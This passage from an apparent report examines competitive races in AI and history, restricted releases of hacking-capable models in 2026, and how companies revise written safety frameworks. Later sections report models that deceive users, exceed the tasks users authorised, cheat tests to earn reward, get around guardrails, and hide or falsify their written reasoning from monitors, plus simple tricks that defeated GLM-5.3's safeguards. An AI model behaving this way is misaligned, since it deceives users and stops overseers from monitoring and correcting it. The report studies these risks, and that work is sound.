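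Less obviously, information tends to increase the danger. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation, including the many in which a small cut in safety would not change who wins, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind can see that a small cut may decide the race. This result holds on average, but information can still make a particular race safer, because a team that discovers its lead is larger than *e* can choose total safety.

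Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would have only a rough idea of one another's capabilities, would dislike some rivals more than others, and would be unsure how safe they were. Other simplifications matter at least as much. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, although careful engineering can also make a product work better. Only the first team to finish counts, and there are no customers, courts or governments to punish a careless winner. All the teams also agree on how dangerous each level of precaution is, although even colleagues such as Fermi and Szilard disagreed about risk. A team that underestimates the danger will be less careful than the formula implies. Since nobody can look up a company's enmity, the numbers show only how the quantities affect one another.

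### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a dangerous technology that people built because they thought an enemy was building it too. In an August letter to Roosevelt, Einstein (1939) gave two signs of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

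Work moved slowly after the letter. The committee that Roosevelt set up had little money, and when the British sent over their report on how a uranium bomb could work, Lyman Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Ord describes how Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two pressed for a larger effort. Fear of Germany dated from 1939, but the large sums came only after physicists had shown that a bomb was feasible.

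Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that fear of a German bomb was greatest in mid-1942, just as the Americans were moving from research to production. That June, Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German project and assumed the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew. Wellerstein thinks he was sincere but points out that the warning also helped him get the faster American programme he wanted.

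Compton was right about what the Germans knew. The historian Mark Walker judges that the two projects had reached similar results by the summer of 1942. But the German army had already given up uranium research to a civilian agency, having concluded after the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941 that it could not affect the outcome of the war. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicists to look for new weapons. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, doubted that a bomb was feasible. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea of a German bomb to that meeting.

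The research itself continued with Speer's support. Walker notes that Heisenberg had argued for it by saying that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. Physicists in both countries pointed to the enemy to keep their funding, and in Germany this argument secured funding for a modest research project.

German planners thought an atomic bomb would take three or four years to build, too long to affect the war, and that the army needed the materials and labour elsewhere. Their estimate was about right. The Americans had far more money and their laboratories were not being bombed, yet they still needed three years from the summer of 1942, and Germany had surrendered by then.

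### What the Allies learned, and when

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was not on course to produce a bomb. It had a source inside Germany, the Austrian chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. Heisenberg's movements were also easier to follow than expected for a man running a secret weapons programme, and there was no sign of the enormous factories a bomb would need.

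In January 1944 General Groves replied that a German bomb did seem unlikely, but that the Allies could not treat the matter as settled until somebody had explained the reports that Germany had enough uranium. In February Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, and by June he was telling them that it had been in one. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the advancing troops into German laboratories, found that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. He still wanted confirmation, which came only in the spring of 1945.

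Wellerstein remarks that the prospect of a German bomb was so frightening that Groves could use even a slight chance of one to justify almost anything. Groves wanted proof that there was no German bomb, and he could get it only through complete victory.

One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos. He was a Polish physicist with the British group there and had joined to deter Hitler. In his 1985 memoir, *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat also concluded that if the bomb was taking the Americans this long, the Germans were unlikely to build one first. His colleagues could have reasoned the same way, since this required no secret intelligence.

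When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He showed that much of it was invented. They still insisted that he tell nobody his reason for going, so he said he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat later asked why others who had joined because of Germany had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that the majority were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

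By late 1944 the Manhattan Project had factories, a timetable, a new enemy to use the bomb on and thousands of people who wanted to see it work, and the disappearance of its only rival did not slow it down. The race model leaves out these reasons to keep going. It assumes that teams adjust their precautions as soon as they know their position in the race.

### The missile gap

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) compares the Manhattan Project with a second American sprint. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a government panel warned that the Soviets were getting ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. If this "missile gap" was real, a surprise Soviet attack might destroy most American bombers on the ground.

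Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join RAND's generous pension plan, because he did not expect to live long enough to draw on it. He had opposed nuclear weapons since his schooldays, but he helped with the build-up because he thought it was the best way to prevent a war.

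The intelligence behind the fear was poor. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency had predicted in 1960 that the Soviets would have 150 of these missiles ready to launch by mid-1961. The Army and Navy had predicted 50, and the Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American missiles, had predicted 200. In September 1961 the agencies made what they called a "sharp downward revision". The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the new figure as 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented and estimated about 50.

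Ellsberg remembered the Soviet total as exactly four missiles, against about forty American ones. Four is lower than the published estimate, although that estimate included the possibility that the Soviets could fire only a token salvo. The United States was ahead by either count. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

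Belfield concludes that the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a build-up, and that the American sprint brought the missile age forward by perhaps five years. But according to the September estimate, the Soviets had skipped their cumbersome first missile to concentrate on a better one, still wanted several hundred launchers, and would have 75 to 125 by mid-1963. If so, the Americans did have a competitor, although they were wrong about the date.

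Later in the 1960s, American forecasters made the opposite error. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that the agency's forecasts missed how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. The American build-up was meant to win the race but may have helped create it. The Soviets already had plans of their own, so it is hard to say how much the build-up contributed.

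Other mistaken races fit Belfield's argument better. In the mid-1950s American estimates put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States built more than 2,500 of its own. In 1956 the Soviets had about thirty of the new bomber in question, and they only ever made 93. The Soviet biological weapons programme, encouraged by mistaken suspicion of the Americans, was another such race.

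### Could they have known?

A reader of Belfield's essay objected that it relies on hindsight. In 1942, the reader argued, nobody could rule out that Hitler would get the bomb first, and the scientists were right to weigh how terrible that would be as well as how likely it was. Isidor Rabi had made the same argument to Fermi in 1939. Szilard's habit of planning for the worst led him to ask for secrecy in 1939 and also to ask for a bomb.

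Belfield accepts the objection for 1942 and calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) also accepts it, but adds that better intelligence might have made the project unnecessary. The later years remain in dispute, and ignorance is a weaker excuse for them. The British had good evidence by the end of 1943, and American officials had satellite-era intelligence that they trusted in 1961, but neither stopped the build-up. Belfield thinks ending a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

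Another reader pointed out that two stories about overestimated enemies do not show that people usually overestimate them. The United States expected the Soviets to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but they took four. Belfield answered that the essay was a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake is more common.

Belfield's main advice is to find out whether a rival exists before racing. This is consistent with the race model, even though teams in the model are safest when they know least. Those teams always have rivals, and they learn only how close those rivals are. If the American physicists had checked in 1944, they would have learned that they had no rival, which in the model is equivalent to having a lead too large to lose.

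### How close are the AI developers?

AI developers have close rivals. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the highest score on 23 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only seven weeks earlier.

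Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within three weeks Anthropic had set a new record of 174 with Claude Fable 5.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) equates eight points on Epoch's index with about four months of progress. Leads like this grow and shrink with each release, so by that conversion Google went from seven weeks behind one Anthropic model to about four months behind the next without getting any worse.

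Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each of these models and the first publicly available closed model with an equal score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Since 2024, several leading open-weight models have come out two to six months after a closed model of the same standard.

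The gap is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks the Chinese model GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could build complete cyberattacks unaided. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

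These figures cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company therefore knows its own position better than its rivals', a situation closest to the middle row of the table above. Test scores are also a poor guide to who can stay competitive. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

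A three-month lead over open-weight models still gives a company some time to test its next model. If it spends six months testing, however, people will already be able to download an equally capable model by the time it releases its own. The company may decide that the testing was worth it anyway, but the delay will not have kept the capability out of anyone's hands for long.

### Has competition shortened testing?

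The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example of competition wearing down safety, recounted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026). When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified its old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so engineers added software that could push the nose down. They later gave this software more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. At each step, somebody assessed the change and found it acceptable. Two airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered the software.

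In the race model, a team knows how much safety it is giving up, but according to Barkett and colleagues, nobody at Boeing made such a choice. They describe a "normalization of deviance", in which people depart slightly from a safety standard, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes the new standard. Competition speeds this up by making every check look like a delay. Eventually the people who want to wait have to prove that there is a danger, whereas before, those who wanted to proceed had to prove that there was none. If this is how it works, competition can lower a company's safety standards while all its managers sincerely believe they have kept them.

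Barkett and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening at the leading AI companies. They cite safety researchers who resigned in public and said that products had come first. They also note that the companies design, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the regulator's certification work on the 737 MAX. This evidence is suggestive, but people who resign over safety are likely to be the most worried employees. Because the study covers three disasters, it also leaves out firms that faced fierce competition and stayed safe, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot show how often such drift ends in failure.

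The argument that competition has shortened AI testing rests mostly on incentives and analogy, though some companies have also loosened written commitments with competitors in mind. The incentives are strong enough that it would be surprising if they had no effect on testing. Stronger evidence would compare how long a company tested similar models with and without a rival's release approaching.

### The trouble with the word "race"

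Some critics think that talk of an AI race is itself harmful. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned against claims of an "AI gap" with China that resembled the missile gap. It noted that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips and the most influential research, and that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in America stayed there. It also cited Missy Cummings, an expert on AI, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not work. Khrushchev faked progress in missiles, even though missiles are easier to count than advances in AI.

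Measurements from late 2026 have made part of this argument out of date. Anyone can download the Kimi model and test it, so the three-month gap is not a bluff. The American advantage in chips remains large, as the Bulletin said, but it has not produced a similarly large lead in released models.

A small gap does not show what the other side intends, though. Belfield feared that people who take the dangers of AI seriously would come to believe that a hostile government was running a crash programme, and would call for one of their own on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In its peak year that project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, equivalent to about $84 billion when Belfield wrote. A Chinese company that releases a good model three months after an American one might just be trying to win customers, so the release is not evidence of such a programme.

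Treating the word "race" as evidence of a Chinese programme could help to bring one about. If American officials announce that they are racing China and fund a sprint, Chinese officials gain a reason to sprint that they may have lacked before. International-relations scholars call the general problem the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. The word "race" also implies a finishing line. The Manhattan Project had one in the first test, but AI companies release a better model every few months, and none reaches a point where it has won and can safely slow down.

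The idea of a race remains useful even if the word is dropped, because companies that deny being in one can still undercut one another's precautions. In the model, they may do so even when their enmity is mild. Ord hoped in 2022 that AI would escape the arms-race dynamic of the 1940s because the world was not on the brink of total war and the developers might be companies, but more companies also means more close rivals.

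Belfield suggests watching for signs of a secret sprint, such as top researchers who stop publishing or unusual purchases of computing power. Soviet physicists detected the American bomb project in much the same way, by noticing that researchers' names were missing from the journals. Watching for these signs would help a government avoid racing against a rival project that doesn't exist. It would help AI companies less, because they already know that their rivals exist and roughly how good their rivals' products are. But a company cannot easily find out how carefully a rival tests its models before release, so it cannot tell whether the rival is keeping an agreement to be careful.

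## How have AI developers decided which models to hold back?

A company can see what its rivals release and to whom, although it cannot watch them test their models. Restricted release means giving a capability only to chosen users, or releasing it in steps. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with a page of plausible prose, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

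OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use GPT-2 to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as false news stories and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training code and the data, and published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish, as biologists and security researchers had.

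### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 in order of size, which is measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The February version had 124 million parameters, the May version 355 million, the August version 774 million, and the full model, released in November, about 1.5 billion. OpenAI called this staged release and intended the gaps to let people study each version before the next came out. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with outside researchers.

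In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had helped select the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. But readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the half-size version, which was already public, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

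The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation is more likely, because the delay kept GPT-2 from few of the people who wanted it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model about five times as large. Vanya Cohen, who had just finished a master's degree, made an open-source version. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its plan mainly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

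Some researchers dismissed the staged release of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF objected that hinting at dangers without backing them up was itself risky. Cohen argued that withholding the model did more to slow work on countermeasures than to stop copying, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little because the work was easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also defended it as a precedent. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he said that AI developers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and, having none, had to create them.

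### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained it to do this, and that the skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. In a month of tests the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that was 27 years old. Software makers had not yet fixed 99 per cent of the flaws it found.

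Anthropic made the decision itself and, in its technical report on the model, attributed it to the "large increase in capabilities" over earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about fifty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own code before anyone else had a comparable model. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

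Anthropic also said that before releasing a model this capable to the public, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less risky model. Simon Willison, a software developer who quoted the statement, thought the dangers were credible and that giving trusted teams a head start justified the delay.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over fifteen countries. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part of the work. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. It also wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for general release and knew of no other developer that did.

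A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The US government soon suspended access to both models for a time.

The two announcements conflict less than they seem to. On 2 June Anthropic had said that it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, because the same question can come from an attacker or a defender. Fable 5's safeguards gave up some precision. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the weaker model would also get some legitimate scientific and security work. After a nine-week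 wait, the general public got a model with its most dangerous uses restricted.

### Was the danger real?

The announcement of Mythos Preview prompted the same suspicion as GPT-2's had. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* found "elements of a publicity stunt" in it, and pointed out that a company with the best model has little to lose by creating a buzz before selling it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

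A few outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been running hacking tests on AI models since 2023, had early access. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when AI was already improving quickly at hacking. In one of the institute's simulated attacks on a network, Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten attempts, and every other model failed. But as Tom Quinn reported, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

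Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equal were often based on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners never used, or on tests that both models had nearly mastered.

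Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, the organisations were also spending far more to find flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

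This supports Anthropic's decision, though for a narrower reason than the thousands of flaws would suggest. If older models could already find most of them, so could the public, and Anthropic mainly held back a better way of turning flaws into attacks. The announcement was certainly good advertising, and Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. But Epoch AI concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that making them widely available would force companies to repair flaws much faster.

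The head start was short in any case, given how good the open-weight GLM-5.3 was at such attacks by September.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google was one of Anthropic's first Glasswing partners. On 2 September 2026 it opened a similar programme, with access limited to governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Four weeks later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and withheld it from the public to keep hackers from misusing it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote in a post that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach" (quoted in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Hürriyet Daily News). Google also volunteered to give the US government early access.

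Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders, without the model's usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may use the tools only for defence and academic research. They may give access only to their own security teams, must track which employees use the tools, and may not share or resell them.

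Google gave no date for a public release and said it would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use it, ending a limit that had lasted thirteen days.

Thirteen days is enough to scan some important software but hardly enough to repair much of it, given how slowly repairs had gone in Project Glasswing. Google was also under pressure to sell the model. The launch came after months of delays, according to Reuters in The Express Tribune's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Google published prices for business customers on the day it announced the limit, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). It would have had less reason to do that if it had expected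 a long wait. The restriction may have been useful, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from an ordinary launch that starts with a few testers.

### Who gets in first

AI developers decide who gets early access to the models they hold back, and that access is valuable. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) described the first recipients of Mythos Preview as "a handful of major technology firms". Those firms could secure their products months before smaller competitors and learn to work with a model those competitors could not buy.

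Anthropic replies that it chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code would do. It estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Securing a widely used operating system also protects the small businesses that run it, even if they aren't part of Project Glasswing. The June expansion added hospitals, power and water companies, and some nonprofits. For everyone else, Anthropic sold a scanning tool based on its public models.

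This is a good solution for shared software, but it doesn't help a small company whose own code has flaws. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and by June it had given access to about 200 organisations. Google's scheme raises a more commercial concern, because applicants have to go through its cloud-computing account managers, and Google sends those who aren't yet customers to a page on getting started.

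### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model itself behaved. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, confirmed the reason. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

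Vetting the users would not have solved this, because even a hospital with good security and good intentions can give a model access to its files and find that the model has done something nobody asked for. So OpenAI gave no customers access to the model. The limit had no end date, and in November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead.

Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but disliked how much depended on OpenAI. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, said that such choices should not rest on a company's voluntary process alone. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell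 a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

Outsiders can test a carmaker's brakes, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. It also had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. Still, it gave up a planned release in a month when its competitors were launching new models, which makes this the hardest of the 2026 decisions to dismiss as marketing.

### Models that stay inside the company

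By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could ever safely release their newest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

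The sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, including by getting around safety guardrails. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before acting. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version, which made them harder to monitor.

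The two dozen sources were anonymous, and their views cannot show how many of their colleagues agree. But senior staff were saying similar things in public. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to be kept safe, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

A company can still use a model that it doesn't release. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the limits on public release would have prevented that attack.

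Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, that it might slow down even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's answer is more relevant because it concerns what happens before release, but both companies are asking outsiders to trust them. Some of the staff who spoke to Mills lacked that trust and feared that executives would put profits first.

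If companies kept their best models to themselves and sold only products built with them, the complaint about favouring large firms would become stronger, because the developers would have an advantage over everyone, including their own Glasswing partners.

### Is restricted release a norm?

Developers have imitated one another. In 2019 Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence adopted staged release after OpenAI did, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a version of its model as large as those already public. In 2026 Google followed Anthropic in releasing a model first to vetted defenders. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google did so again when it launched another model on 29 October. OpenAI also gives only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted access to its hacking-capable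 models.

Similar decisions alone do not make a norm, because companies facing the same danger and the same government may reach them separately. A norm also requires an expectation that others should comply. Anthropic hoped that Project Glasswing would push institutions towards new "operating norms", but these largely concerned how defenders find and repair flaws. It came closer to expressing that expectation when it warned that other developers could release such models without safeguards.

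Companies that do not hold models back have drawn little criticism. Even the Anthropic researchers who defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards were testing the model rather than accusing its developer of breaking a shared rule. In both 2019 and 2026, much of the criticism was directed at companies that had restricted a model, for exaggerating the danger or trusting the wrong people.

The expectation is also vague. In Finnemore's terms, "release dangerous models carefully" is a principle rather than a norm. Three American companies now seem to agree that defenders should be the first to get a model that is strong at hacking, but they have not agreed on how strong it has to be or how long the head start should last. Of the two limits in 2026 that ended in a public release, one lasted nine weeks and the other thirteen days. The only precedent for a model that deceives its users is one decision by OpenAI.

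## Do written safety commitments bind the AI companies that make them?

Before the release decisions of 2026, most leading AI developers had published frontier safety frameworks, which state which model capabilities would trigger which precautions, including when the developer would hold a model back. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's promises as "if-then" commitments. The company could not know what its models would be able to do three years later, but it could decide in advance what it would have to do if one of them could help somebody make a weapon.

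### From a test to a precaution

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In May 2025 the company's evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. It became the first model to trigger Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) precautions, according to a Time article described in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The precautions include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around it, and security against theft of the model.

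The test is the hardest part to get right. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also tend to come out before such trials end.

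Anthropic applied the precautions despite its doubts, at what it considered a reasonable cost. If precautions were more expensive, the same uncertainty could make it easy to decide against them. Williams and Freund, researchers at the research organisation GovAI, report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic later gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy. They write that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because that could mean very costly precautions or even a pause.

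### How the frameworks spread

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had no legal force. The companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

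According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such risk management is still voluntary.

Chinese companies have mostly made more general promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a fuller framework as an example for developers to follow. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop further development or release.

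The Seoul commitments created a shared expectation that companies publish a framework, but there is no such expectation yet for restricted release. A company can also meet the expectation to publish and still change the commitments in its framework.

### What happens when companies revise them

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, seven of which had been published in more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments from one to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" was material, but renumbering a section was not.

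Zhu then asked whether a reader of only the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts gave this information for 140 changes (36 per cent) and did not mention 118 (30 per cent). For the other 134, they named only the general area or left out the direction. The study's main figure, 64 per cent undisclosed, includes these vague mentions. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

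OpenAI weakened a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the pace as an example. It removed the example while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was more open, stating in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

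Companies tended to weaken their existing commitments. Of 306 material changes, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure somewhat overstates the weakening, because it counts a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and it leaves out 173 new commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, which is generous, the share falls to about 48 per cent.

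In their accounts, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the figures fall to 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. So companies were vaguer about weakening a commitment but hardly more likely to omit the change.

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the sorting and all the cross-checks, and no one besides Zhu independently coded the changes. The models' classifications matched closely on whether a commitment had weakened, but less closely on whether the company had announced the change, so the finding about weakening is more reliable.

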